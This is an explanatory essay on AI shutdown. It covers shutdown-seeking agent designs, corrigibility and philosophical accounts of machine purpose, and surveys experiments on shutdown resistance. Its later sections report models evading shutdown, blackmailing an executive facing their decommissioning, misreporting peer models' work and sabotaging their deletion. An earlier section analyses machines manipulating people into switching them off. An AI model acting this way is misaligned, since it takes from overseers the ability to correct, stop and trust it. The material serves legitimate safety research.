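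Suppose a robot of this kind earns 0.7 for each hour of work and 0.2 for each hour of idling. Being off is worth 0, the worst of the three. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, work is worth −0.3 and idling −0.8. The robot still prefers work to idling, but being off is now the best option. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference, but here it does because being off is still worth 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, and will seek it if they are always negative.

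They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent capable of destroying itself does so instead of making itself more intelligent. They also concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a significant design challenge.

Another of their results suggests that a machine that seeks shutdown could come to doubt an off button that sometimes works. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each time it survives a danger, it becomes more confident that the danger wasn't real. Suppose a machine thinks it equally likely that its off button works half the time or never works. If it presses the button five times and is still on, it will think there is only about a 3% chance that the button ever works, and may start looking for another way to get shut down.

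Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building machines whose only final goal is shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* notes that such a machine is fairly safe but would shut itself down instead of doing anything useful. Goldstein and Robinson would therefore put barriers between the machine and its switch, and remove them once it had done its work. For example, designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code. A machine that could not crack the code would have to do its work before it could shut down, while one that could would open the safe and switch itself off, and would have no reason to use its skill against people.

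They argue that this goal is easier to specify than human flourishing, since designers could define shutdown as the machine's use of computing power falling below some threshold. It also gives the machine a natural stopping point. A machine whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips might keep making and counting them to be surer it had succeeded, but a machine that has shut down can't keep checking that it is off.

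Training could still instil a slightly different goal. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of a machine that cares about pressing the button rather than being off, and so disconnects the button to keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that comes to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake. If it values being off at 10 and each minute spent approaching the switch at 1, then after ten minutes it has gained as much as it would by arriving, and it can gain more by never arriving.

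### False alarms

Soares and colleagues rejected machines of this kind because they would have a reason to manipulate people into switching them off. Suppose that people switch the machine off after 90% of finished tasks, because they sometimes forget or want something else done, but after 99% of alarms. If being off is worth 1 to the machine and staying on is worth 0, its options are worth:

- Finish the task: 0.90
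- Cause an alarm: 0.99

Suppose a machine's goal is to be shut down, and people switch it off 90% of the time when it does useful work and 99% of the time when it frightens them. It does better to cause alarm as long as its attempts to frighten people work more than 0.90 / 0.99 = 91% of the time. People have good reason to stop a dangerous machine more reliably than a useful one, so causing alarm will often be the machine's better option. Promising to switch it off after every finished task might not be enough. If it finishes only 98% of its tasks, working gives it a 98% chance of being shut down, which is still less than the 99% chance it gets by frightening people.

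Goldstein and Robinson reply that these failures are safe ones. If a machine that is supposed to make cute pictures of animals makes disturbing ones to get itself switched off, its designers can switch it off and change its environment before trying again. This reply is good in that case, but weaker if a robot starts a fire to get itself switched off.

They also suggest a slow shutdown, in which people respond to misbehaviour by cutting the machine's computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed up the process. If this is worth only half as much to the machine as being off, causing an alarm is worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and the machine does the task. This works only if people stick to the slow method even when frightened, and the machine expects them to. If they panicked and cut the power at once in 90% of cases, causing an alarm would be worth 0.99 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 ×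 0.5) = 0.94, again more than working.

A third suggestion is to build shutdown-seeking machines only during development, to test the process safely, and then to give other goals to the machines that people use. Goldstein and Robinson accept that those machines would no longer have the tripwire. They argue that manipulation would be a decisive objection only if nobody could design effective barriers. That may be a fair defence of further research, but anyone relying on such a machine would need evidence that its barriers worked.

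### Conitzer's safety valve

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, treats the goal of shutdown as a failsafe for a machine that turns out to be more capable than its designers expected. The machine's primary goal is to be off, and its secondary goal, if it fails at the first, is to help people. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that limit what a program can reach, with the off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that any dangerous ability would let the machine get out and reach the switch. For example, designers worried about manipulation could let the machine out of the inner sandbox if it solved certain puzzles about what people think, as long as the puzzles were easier than manipulating anyone.

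Conitzer sketches a proof that developers would never create a dangerous machine if four conditions held for every dangerous level of ability:

1. Some lower level is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a machine between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That machine immediately breaks out and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop building stronger machines.

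Suppose that machines can break out at an ability of 60 and become dangerous at 80. Developers who test machines at 50, 70 and 90 will see the second one shut itself down. If they stop there, they never build the third. If they go straight from 50 to 90, they get no warning. Conitzer calls his assumptions rather strong and says he states them to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. Designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and training would have to produce a machine that really pursued the goal they gave it. He also worries that developers would respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and carrying on.

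The scheme could also fail after years of success, if a machine that people had come to depend on finally worked out how to reach its switch and turn itself off. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that a machine will solve either straight away or never. He sees the scheme as an addition to other safety methods, which could still be used to make the secondary goal a good one.

### What the person at the switch decides

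The designers of a corrigible machine fix its final goal, which is to keep its principal in charge. That goal lets the principal decide nearly everything the machine tries to do and change her mind at any time. She has this power because she is its principal, so a burglar who finds the off switch can stop the machine but can't give it new tasks unless it also accepts him as its principal.

People who control the off switch of a machine that wants to be off are more like its employers. They choose its instrumental goals by deciding what it must do before they switch it off, but they do not choose its final goal. Goldstein and Robinson expect that the machine might resist an attempt to remove that final goal. The switch holders' influence comes from being able to keep the machine running, and they lose it if the machine finds a way to switch itself off.

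## The view that a switch can govern behaviour without giving a machine its purposes

People can get work out of a machine by offering to switch it off if it wants to be off, or by threatening to switch it off if it wants to stay on. Holders of the fifth view accept that such a threat can be very effective, but deny that it gives the machine a new purpose.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robot's own project is to photograph every bird in the garden, and that the person who holds its switch wants the hedge trimmed. A day spent entirely on birds is worth 10 to the robot. A day that includes the hedge is worth 6, because it leaves less time for the birds. If the robot refuses, the holder shuts it down with probability q before it has taken any photographs. Its options are worth:

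- Trim the hedge: 6
- Refuse: 10(1 − q)

The robot trims the hedge only if q is above 0.4. To get q that high, the holder has to notice refusals and act on them. If she notices 60% of them and shuts the robot down after half of those, q is 0.3, refusing is worth 7, and the robot doesn't trim the hedge.

Now suppose that the robot can disable its switch, but doing so lowers its payoff by 3. This leaves it with 7, which is more than it gets by trimming. It will refuse openly if q is below 0.3 and disable the switch if q is higher, so no threat will make it trim the hedge. The holder could still get some work from the robot by asking for a task that lowers its payoff by no more than 3. She could also make the switch harder to disable. If a failed attempt leads to a shutdown, an attempt that works with probability p is worth 10p − 3, and trimming is better unless p is above 0.9.

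None of this changes what the robot wants. If the holder goes on holiday and q falls to 0, the robot goes back to its birds, whereas a robot that had come to care about the hedge would keep trimming it.

The threat also works only if shutdown is a loss to the robot. Suppose the designers have compensated it for shutdown, as on the third view, so that it gets 10 whenever someone presses the switch. Refusing is then worth 10 whatever q is. The holder can still stop the robot, but threatening to do so no longer gives it a reason to comply. The threat also fails if she only ever pauses the robot and the project will still be worth 9 when it restarts. Refusing is then worth at least 9, so the robot has no reason to touch the hedge.

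*Mortal Machines* (2025), a workshop paper on artificial life, discusses what mortality means for processes that people can copy, pause, reset or erase. These are very different threats. The robot might lose an afternoon if paused, or all its photographs if reset. Erasing it would end the project unless a copy existed elsewhere.

*Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* reports a related argument by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a conscious machine without human vulnerability and mortality would be indifferent to human values. The paper replies that this difference need not bring the machine into conflict with people, and that a machine with no lifespan to limit its imagination might think better about the welfare of future generations. That seems fair, but such a machine would do people good because of what it already valued, and the person at the switch would have little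 to threaten it with.

### Purposes that come from a being's own organisation

One philosophical tradition holds that a being has purposes of its own only if it produces and maintains itself. On this view, neither a designer nor whoever controls the switch could simply give a machine its own purposes.

In *What am I for?*, Taylor (2020) discusses purpose through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), which gave robots their name. In its last scene, a robot called Helena asks another, "What am I for, Primus?" Taylor points out that a thermostat is for keeping a room at a constant temperature and a heat-seeking missile is for hitting its target, but that both get their purposes from their designers, whereas an organism's purpose is intrinsic to it.

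Taylor takes his account of the difference from Immanuel Kant, who in the *Critique of Judgment* of 1790 called organisms "natural purposes". By this Kant meant that an organism is both cause and effect of itself. He gave the example of a tree, which meets the description in three ways:

1. It comes from a parent tree and produces offspring, so the species keeps producing itself.
2. It grows by turning what it takes in into more of its own substance, which then takes in more.
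3. Its parts keep each other alive, since the leaves need the trunk and the trunk needs the leaves.

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) divide Kant's idea into two conditions. Each part must exist for the sake of the others and the whole, and the parts must produce one another. Machines can meet the first condition, but generally only living things meet the second. A motor in NEO's arm exists for the sake of the hand, but it did not make the hand and cannot repair it.

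In *R.U.R.*, the engineer young Rossum builds his robots without anything he considers unnecessary. The robots struggle to gain the ability to reproduce. The third act centres on who has the manuscript that explains how to make more of them. Taylor suggests that if they succeeded, they might be on the way to finding their own purpose. He treats reproduction as only one component of that, which seems wise. A mule cannot reproduce but plainly has ends of its own, so the second and third of Kant's points probably matter more.

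Froese and Ziemke belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that an organism's mind grows out of its activity in keeping itself alive. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism has to keep going to exist at all. NEO can be switched off overnight and still be the same robot in the morning, which is not possible for a dog. For Jonas, this difference is why an organism is concerned with its own existence and a target-seeking torpedo is not.

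Froese and Ziemke therefore think that designers can't give a robot purposes of its own by adding a component for them. They discuss a robot with two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but saying it wants a drink is a metaphor at best. The same would apply to the 10 in the bird example, which describes the robot's choices. On the enactive account, nothing in the garden matters to the robot itself.

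Some living things can also exist at rest, which weakens Jonas's contrast. A dry seed can lie in a drawer for years with almost no metabolism and then grow. His defenders could reply that the seed came from a plant that made itself and will grow into another, which no robot does. But then self-production is what matters, and being able to switch a machine off and on again does not settle whether it has purposes. Froese and Ziemke concede that the link between metabolism and a meaningful perspective is not logically necessary, and ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the whole theory.

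By the definition in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007), a robot that has to work to avoid being shut down is not in the same position as an organism that has to keep going to survive. The paper defines an autonomous system as a set of processes that depend on one another and together maintain a distinct identity under precarious conditions, meaning that each process would tend to run down without the rest. The robot's motors and memory would not decay if it stopped serving whoever holds the switch. Someone else might shut it down, but it does nothing to rebuild itself in the meantime. *Glamour muscles* (2023) makes a similar point about fragility in general, which does not make whirlpools or soufflés living intelligences.

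Di Paolo and Iizuka leave open the possibility of artificial autonomy. They would have designers create conditions in which a system could form its own identity, instead of specifying that identity in advance, and they suspect that this need not involve a metabolism. A designer who succeeded would have built a machine whose purposes she had not chosen, which would be a commercial problem. In *R.U.R.*, when Helena Glory, a visitor to the factory, wants the robots to have souls, the technical director answers that this would not be in the company's interest. Froese, in *What is ‘the Secret of Life’?*, asks what would happen if conscious machines disliked their tasks and stopped complying. He contrasts them with present robots, which care no more about success or failure than a broken microwave oven does.

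Here, "purposes" means ends that matter to the being that has them. A machine without any could still behave as if it had a goal, and that goal could be one that nobody who controlled the switch wanted. The arithmetic of the hedge would be the same whether the robot loved birds or had picked up the project through a programming error.

### Machines that never evolved to survive

A more familiar argument is that machines have no drive to survive because they did not evolve. Animals that tried to stay alive left more descendants, so animals today try hard to survive. Machines have no such ancestry. *Instrumental succession* warns that much speculation about AI ignores this difference between an evolved history and an engineered one, and so assumes that advanced systems will behave much like people. According to *Robots* (2022), computers, unlike organisms, have no needs. A computer can sit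 idle forever and does not complain or rebel when its power goes off.

In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) divides a century of AI techniques into two camps, one inspired by computation and the other by cybernetics and artificial life. The second made deep learning possible, but he argues that researchers nearly always thought in the first camp's terms when they decided what problems AI should solve. They therefore built tools for people to use, with no agency or motivations of their own. Harvey concludes that "the robots could not care less" and that any risk of them taking over is the fault of their human users.

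If Harvey is right, a threat to switch off a machine is a threat to whoever is using it. A thief who has set a stolen robot to work may give up when someone cuts its power, but the robot has nothing to gain or lose.

Omohundro's chess robot protects itself without any inherited fear of death. *Moral zombies* objects to his calling this a "drive", since the word suggests that the machine feels a pull, as a hungry person does. The paper argues that calling an algorithm driven means only that it does what people designed it to do and may find new ways of doing it. The complaint about the word is reasonable, but the robot's calculation never depended on a feeling. Animals value survival for its own sake because they evolved to. Machines did not evolve, which gives some reason to think that they don't value survival in this way, but much less reason to think that a capable machine with a long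 task would be indifferent to its off switch.

The lack of a survival drive could also be temporary, because some researchers want to supply one. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* suggests giving neural networks drives that ensure their long-term survival, for example through artificial evolution. "Robots" expects that machines with needs would look for energy, repair themselves and find ways to reproduce. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, considers this biological kind of agency a more plausible danger than runaway superintelligence, and one that requires little intelligence. Bacteria, for example, maintain themselves against people's wishes without being intelligent.

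### Selection as a source of purpose

Evolution also provides the best argument against the fifth view. If natural selection gave organisms their purposes without any intention, then a person who keeps some machines and scraps others might give machines their purposes using only an off switch.

The argument relies on a theory of function that Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, traces to philosophers including Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever effect led to the selection of earlier traits of its type. A butterfly's colouring has the function of keeping predators away because that effect helped earlier butterflies with the same colouring survive. The theory explains purposes without a designer, and the butterfly need not know anything about predators.

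Suppose a company has 1,000 household robots that run slightly different software, and only 10% of them stop promptly when told. Each month, the company scraps half of the robots that don't stop promptly and replaces them by copying all the remaining robots at the same rate. The ratio of prompt robots to the rest then doubles every month. It rises from 1 to 9 at the start to 32 to 9 after five months, when about 78% of the robots stop promptly. After ten months, more than 99% do.

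The company has not reprogrammed any of the robots, but those in this fleet stop when told because the company kept the ones that did and scrapped the others. On accounts like Wright's and Millikan's, stopping on command is now part of what the software is for. The company has achieved much more than the holder of the hedge-trimmer's switch did, since its robots would go on stopping promptly even if it gave up scrapping them.

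The company may still not have chosen what its robots want. Suppose half of the original robots that stopped promptly did so because they gave weight to people's orders, and the other half because they had worked out what happens to robots that disobey. The company can't tell them apart, so both kinds multiply at the same rate. After ten months, each makes up almost half of the fleet. Stopping has the same function in both, but the second kind will disobey as soon as it is safe.

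People's desires can also differ from the function those desires evolved to serve. "Instrumental succession" describes reproduction as the primary terminal goal of humans. That may describe what selection favoured, but a great many people use contraception, and most of them would not recognise reproduction as their final goal. Selection gave people a liking for sex and for children, which usually led to reproduction in their ancestors' conditions. A company that scraps disobedient robots might likewise end up with robots that like something that usually goes with obedience, rather than obedience itself.

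Popa objects to an earlier step in the argument. She denies that artificial selection gives artificial creatures functions the way natural selection gives them to organisms. In one of her examples, a program from 1991, a person picked computer-generated images and the program bred the next generation from them, so images survived because they suited his taste. Popa argues that automating the choice makes no real difference, because a programmer still has to decide what the program selects for. In her view, the selection is part of the design, and the goals remain the programmer's.

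The obvious objection is that farmers do the same with animals. Popa discusses a version of it from the philosopher Elselijn Kingma, who points out that cows which gave more milk than their calves needed survived and reproduced because people kept them. Kingma adds that one could equally say that cows domesticated people, by favouring adults who could digest milk. Popa replies that only the people acted with intentions, since they set out to get more milk and no cow set out to change human digestion. She accepts that breeding involves biological functions, but argues that people have modified or borrowed them for their own ends.

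Her reply seems to establish whose purposes an artificially selected machine serves, but it does not show that selection fails to shape those purposes. In a way, it strengthens the case that the person with the switch shapes them. If a selected machine's goals are the selector's, then whoever decides which machines to keep helps set those goals.

Popa applies the same reasoning to xenobots, which are tiny living machines made of frog cells. In 2020, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find designs that could move or carry objects, then shaped clumps of cells by hand to match. The researchers chose these tasks, which were not what the cells had evolved to do. Popa thinks we would learn more about autonomy from xenobots if they developed behaviour outside the limits people had set. She suggests that even the ability to reproduce might not be enough, because it might amount to no more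 than selective breeding.

Reproduction would matter more if people stopped choosing which robots reproduce. Nitschke and Eiben, in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, ask whether robots can have children, given that so far people make them. If robots copied themselves freely and were removed mainly by people switching them off, selection would favour the robots that were best at avoiding being switched off, whether by obeying people or by hiding from them.

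### Whether training works in this way

Developers usually make a modern AI model by starting with one neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly changing the numbers a little in whichever direction would have improved its score. Because they keep the same network throughout instead of scrapping thousands of rivals, training looks more like schooling than breeding.

Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because the actions that earn rewards become more common. Popa cites the philosopher Justin Garson's looser version of the theory, which requires only that a trait did something that helped it persist better than some alternative in a population. A habit that survives training because it earned rewards arguably fits, if a network's competing habits count as a population. This stretches Garson's theory, because he had biological traits in mind and distinguishes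 their functions from those of artefacts. Developers also select in the ordinary sense when they train several versions of a model, release the best and abandon the others.

Bird and Layzell's radio circuit and the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin help to test how much control selection gives the person doing it. In both cases, selection or training strongly shaped what the machine's behaviour was aimed at, but the machine that passed the test differed from what the people running the test had in mind.

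The counter-case is partly right, because someone who repeatedly decides which machines or habits survive can shape goals as well as behaviour, though only as precisely as the selection test allows. But pressing an off switch is not usually such a decision. When NEO's owner turns it off for the night, the same software starts up in the morning, and no other version has gained from the interruption. Her use of the switch would shape the goals of later robots only if 1X collected records of it and used them to decide how to train robots or which version to keep.

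A robot that learns while it works is a partial exception, because being stopped can affect what it comes to value. The Sarsa robot learned to stay out of the study because its owner kept stopping it there, while the Q-learning robot did not. The learning method, which the designers had chosen, therefore determined whether the owner's use of the switch taught the robot anything.

### Whose goals they are

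In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people design, make, own and operate robots, and that robots are "entirely our responsibility". She says that people determine robots' goals directly, indirectly by specifying their intelligence, or even more indirectly by specifying how they acquire it. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she does not want anyone to mistake them for persons. In slides for an *Ethics panel*, she adds that this authorship makes our relationship to robots fundamentally different from our relationship to humans or other evolved systems.

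She has little patience with moral objections to switching off a robot. When she worked on a humanoid robot in the 1990s, well-educated colleagues told her unprompted that unplugging it would be unethical, even though the robot did not work at all. She writes that someone who is tired of a robot can just turn it off without asking its opinion.

Bryson worries most that people will escape blame by saying a machine made its own decisions. Normally, the operator is at fault for damage done with a tool, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. She gives the example of an unstaffed railway station where an early Sunday train fails to stop. The ticket machines may work in several languages, but nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. She expects that companies would accept less and less responsibility if the law let people blame robots.

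Bryson's claim that people determine robots' goals is true of the CoinRun agent only in a weak sense. Its trainers caused it to have its goal, but they did not choose that goal and did not know about it until someone moved the coin. Bryson could still be right about who is to blame, even if selection and training often give machines goals that nobody intended. A dog's owner has to answer for a bite she never wanted, and a company can likewise answer for a goal that its training produced by accident.

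The "we" in her argument also covers people with very different powers. 1X decides how to train Redwood and which version to release, while the owner assigns the chores and can turn the robot off. If NEO learned the wrong goal in training, the owner could fairly be blamed for leaving it running after noticing signs of the problem, but she would have had no part in giving it that goal and could not replace it.

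## Do present AI models let themselves be switched off?

Present AI models usually let themselves be switched off. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ordered seven AI models to stop partway through a task, and the models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of task. In an earlier experiment, though, three models interfered with their own shutdown in about nine runs out of ten. Researchers call behaviour that prevents or delays a shutdown "shutdown resistance", whatever its cause.

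The reason models resist shutdown matters for the five views. If they resist because shutdown would leave a job unfinished, they are behaving much like Omohundro's chess robot. If they resist because nobody told them which of two instructions ranks higher, developers may only need to write better instructions. A model that resisted in order to survive would have a final goal that neither its developer nor its user meant to give it.

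### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned the model that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. They ran more than 100,000 trials, according to Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop* (2026). Their results were published in 2026 under a title that names incomplete tasks as the cause of the resistance.

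Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He finds this unsurprising, since Schlatter and his colleagues had asked the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown, which cut resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if that interfered with its task, the rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% once the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

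*The Law of Stop* reports that the highest rate at which any model resisted shutdown, even with an explicit instruction to allow it, was 97%, well above Thorstad's 72%. The researchers varied the wording of the instruction and whether it appeared in the user's message or in the developer's standing instructions to the model, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test.

These models behave a little like the coffee robot that gives some weight to people's orders but more to its task. One plain sentence was enough to make o3 and GPT-5 put people's orders ahead of the maths, while Grok 4 needed a much stronger one.

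Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model steered a robot dog on patrol around a room, using the dog's camera to see. A big red button in the room would shut the dog down at its next action. When the model saw a person press it, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials on the real robot, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in the simulation but did not end it. The button worked through software that the model could reach, so we can learn little from the test about an emergency stop that cuts the power directly.

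### Clearer instructions

In 2025 Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, asked whether the maths experiment showed a drive to survive or had a more ordinary explanation. They built a close copy of the experiment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything except going straight ahead with the shutdown as a failure, even if the model only looked around briefly first.

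| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say a shutdown notice may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions rank complying above everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the order comes after the task | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The instructions also explained how to accept the shutdown, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating this as acceptance.

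Gemini's written reasoning suggests another kind of confusion. In a third of the failed runs in the original version, it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. It did so in 89% of the failures after a warning, though there were far fewer of these. Some apparent resistance may therefore be an attempt to solve what the model treats as a trick question.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even in their own experiment, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs in their copy of the experiment. A user who writes a sensible instruction to allow shutdown therefore can't be sure that it will work.

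The researchers told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced because they most expected a drive to survive to appear under that threat. Thorstad thinks the same information gives the model a reason for the shutdown, which could make it more willing to accept it. If he is right, the test was less severe than it looks.

### What would count as a wish to survive

A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival as a final goal, or only because it needs to keep running to finish its task. A confused model may have no settled preference and not know which instruction ranks higher. Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of an experiment at a time. The table gives the expected effect on resistance in each case.

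| Change | Wish to survive | Devotion to the task | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order comes after the task | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Shutdown becomes permanent | Increases | Changes little | Changes little |
| Another system will finish the task | Continues | Stops | Changes little |
| Instructions rank shutdown above the task | Continues | Continues | Stops |

The last row only roughly separates the explanations, because a firm instruction could also override a weak wish to survive or a weak drive to finish the task.

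In the first two rows, the DeepMind results count against a wish to survive, because Gemini complied every time once the task was finished and the threat of being wiped made no difference. In the last row, they favour either confusion or a devotion to the task that was easy to override. Grok 4's behaviour fits devotion better, since it kept resisting in 67% of runs after the researchers told it to comply even at the expense of the task.

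Palisade's researchers also considered whether their wording had led models to infer that the situation was fictional. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that they think this cannot be the whole explanation, because models still resisted when it was clear that only their computer environment would be shut down. This also weakens the survival explanation, since the model itself would not have been switched off. The researchers suspect that training has taught models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully.

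A more direct test would leave out the unfinished task and ask the model for a judgement. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios in which a company is deciding whether to shut down one AI system and adopt another. The model plays the system in use, its possible replacement, or neither. If it defended the system in use only when playing that system, its stake in the decision would be affecting its advice. Even then, it might only be playing the part it was given, without trying to preserve itself.

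### The dispute over the maths experiment

The two teams' explanations overlap. One of Palisade's authors has said that both attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade never claimed to have found a survival drive. He does not think it matters much that some instruction can remove the behaviour. He argues that there are so many possible prompts that someone can nearly always find one that removes or produces a given behaviour, so it matters how hard the researchers had to look. He says Palisade's team came across shutdown resistance on about the second thing they tried.

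People still disagree about how worrying it is if models resist shutdown only to complete a task. A critic of the DeepMind analysis argued that instrumental convergence predicts this behavior. A model need not care about its survival from one conversation to the next, because nearly any task will give it a new reason to stay on. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a goal taken from instructions is much less dangerous than one the model has in every context. If developers can set the goal in plain language, they can also write that allowing shutdown always takes priority over the task.

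The reply fits what happened with the models DeepMind tested, where such a sentence did work. If the reply is right, whoever writes the instructions also has more influence over the model's purpose than whoever holds the switch. But someone has to think to write the sentence, and the critic expects training on longer tasks to make models harder to restrain this way. Neither experiment tested that prediction, because both used short tasks.

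Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer a danger of catastrophe. None of the models would have done significant harm by carrying on, the experiment covers only one task, and the problem lies largely with Grok 4. The last point holds only when researchers told the models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put models from several developers in charge of email at a simulated company that planned to decommission them. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a March 2026 finding by a Google DeepMind team that such results came largely from prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. Without that language, the risk fell to almost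 nothing, and the researchers noted that businesses almost never write such prompts. This behavior, too, looks more like pursuit of a goal than an attempt to survive, but it is still worrying that a model will blackmail someone because a prompt stresses its goal.

### Models that protect other models

In the spring of 2026, computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz published results that devotion to a task does not explain. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model had to assess another model's work or look after the files that contained the other model. Doing this job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown, and the researchers said nothing about preventing it.

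Kahn reports that all seven models protected the other model at significant rates, by misreporting its work or interfering with its shutdown. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro saved the other model's files from deletion in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. The seven also protected models that had been uncooperative, though less often.

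In the study, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present, but in only 1% when it was alone. A simple drive for self-preservation should not depend on whether another model is present. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it shut down, the other model would "lose its partner".

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models do this. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, a genuine preference for preservation, and safety training that made models too quick to see harm. The researchers have suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*), which seems at least as plausible as loyalty among machines. If it is right, developers who tried to make models considerate have made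 some of them considerate towards software, much as CoinRun's trainers got an agent that ran to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin.

Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, studied groups of agents in September 2026, testing 17 models. Financial Express reports that agents in groups sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. The researchers had given the agents no task to complete before the shutdown. They had asked the agents only to examine their surroundings, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German trade report.

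Sabotage was more common when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents took part. It was less common when the agents didn't know the agent facing shutdown, when the setting made shutdown look routine, or when the researchers explicitly forbade interference. It almost disappeared when the agents had an unrelated task, but rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

The effect of finality fits a wish to survive, except that the survival at stake was another agent's. The effect of the unrelated task suggests otherwise, since a strong commitment to saving a companion should not disappear when someone supplies other work. A model with nothing to do, in a setting where the only notable thing is an approaching shutdown, may act out the story it seems to be in. Hagendorff says that the agents even spoke of murder, according to the headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten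 sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026). They could have learned to talk that way from human writing without having any feelings about it.

Whatever the cause, this is a practical problem for anyone who plans to have AI agents supervise each other, because an agent may be reluctant to report on another or to switch it off when necessary.

### Interrupting ordinary work

Most of these experiments put shutdown at the centre of an invented situation. Biyani, Thornley and colleagues instead took records of agents doing ordinary software work and inserted an order to stop. The records covered 50 bug-fixing tasks, 50 command-line tasks and 50 sessions with real developers. They tested seven models on each record, using six kinds of order at ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The orders included a plain instruction to stop and announcements of an emergency, a cancelled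 task or a nearly exhausted budget.

A model that gets such a message may reasonably wonder who sent it, so the researchers let it check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its trusted operator. They also ran some tests without this check, and others in which they planted a false order in a file the model was reading, where the right response was to ignore it. The first four columns of figures below give the percentage of genuine orders the model did not comply with.

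| Model | Fixing faults | Typed commands | Real sessions | Typed commands, no check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
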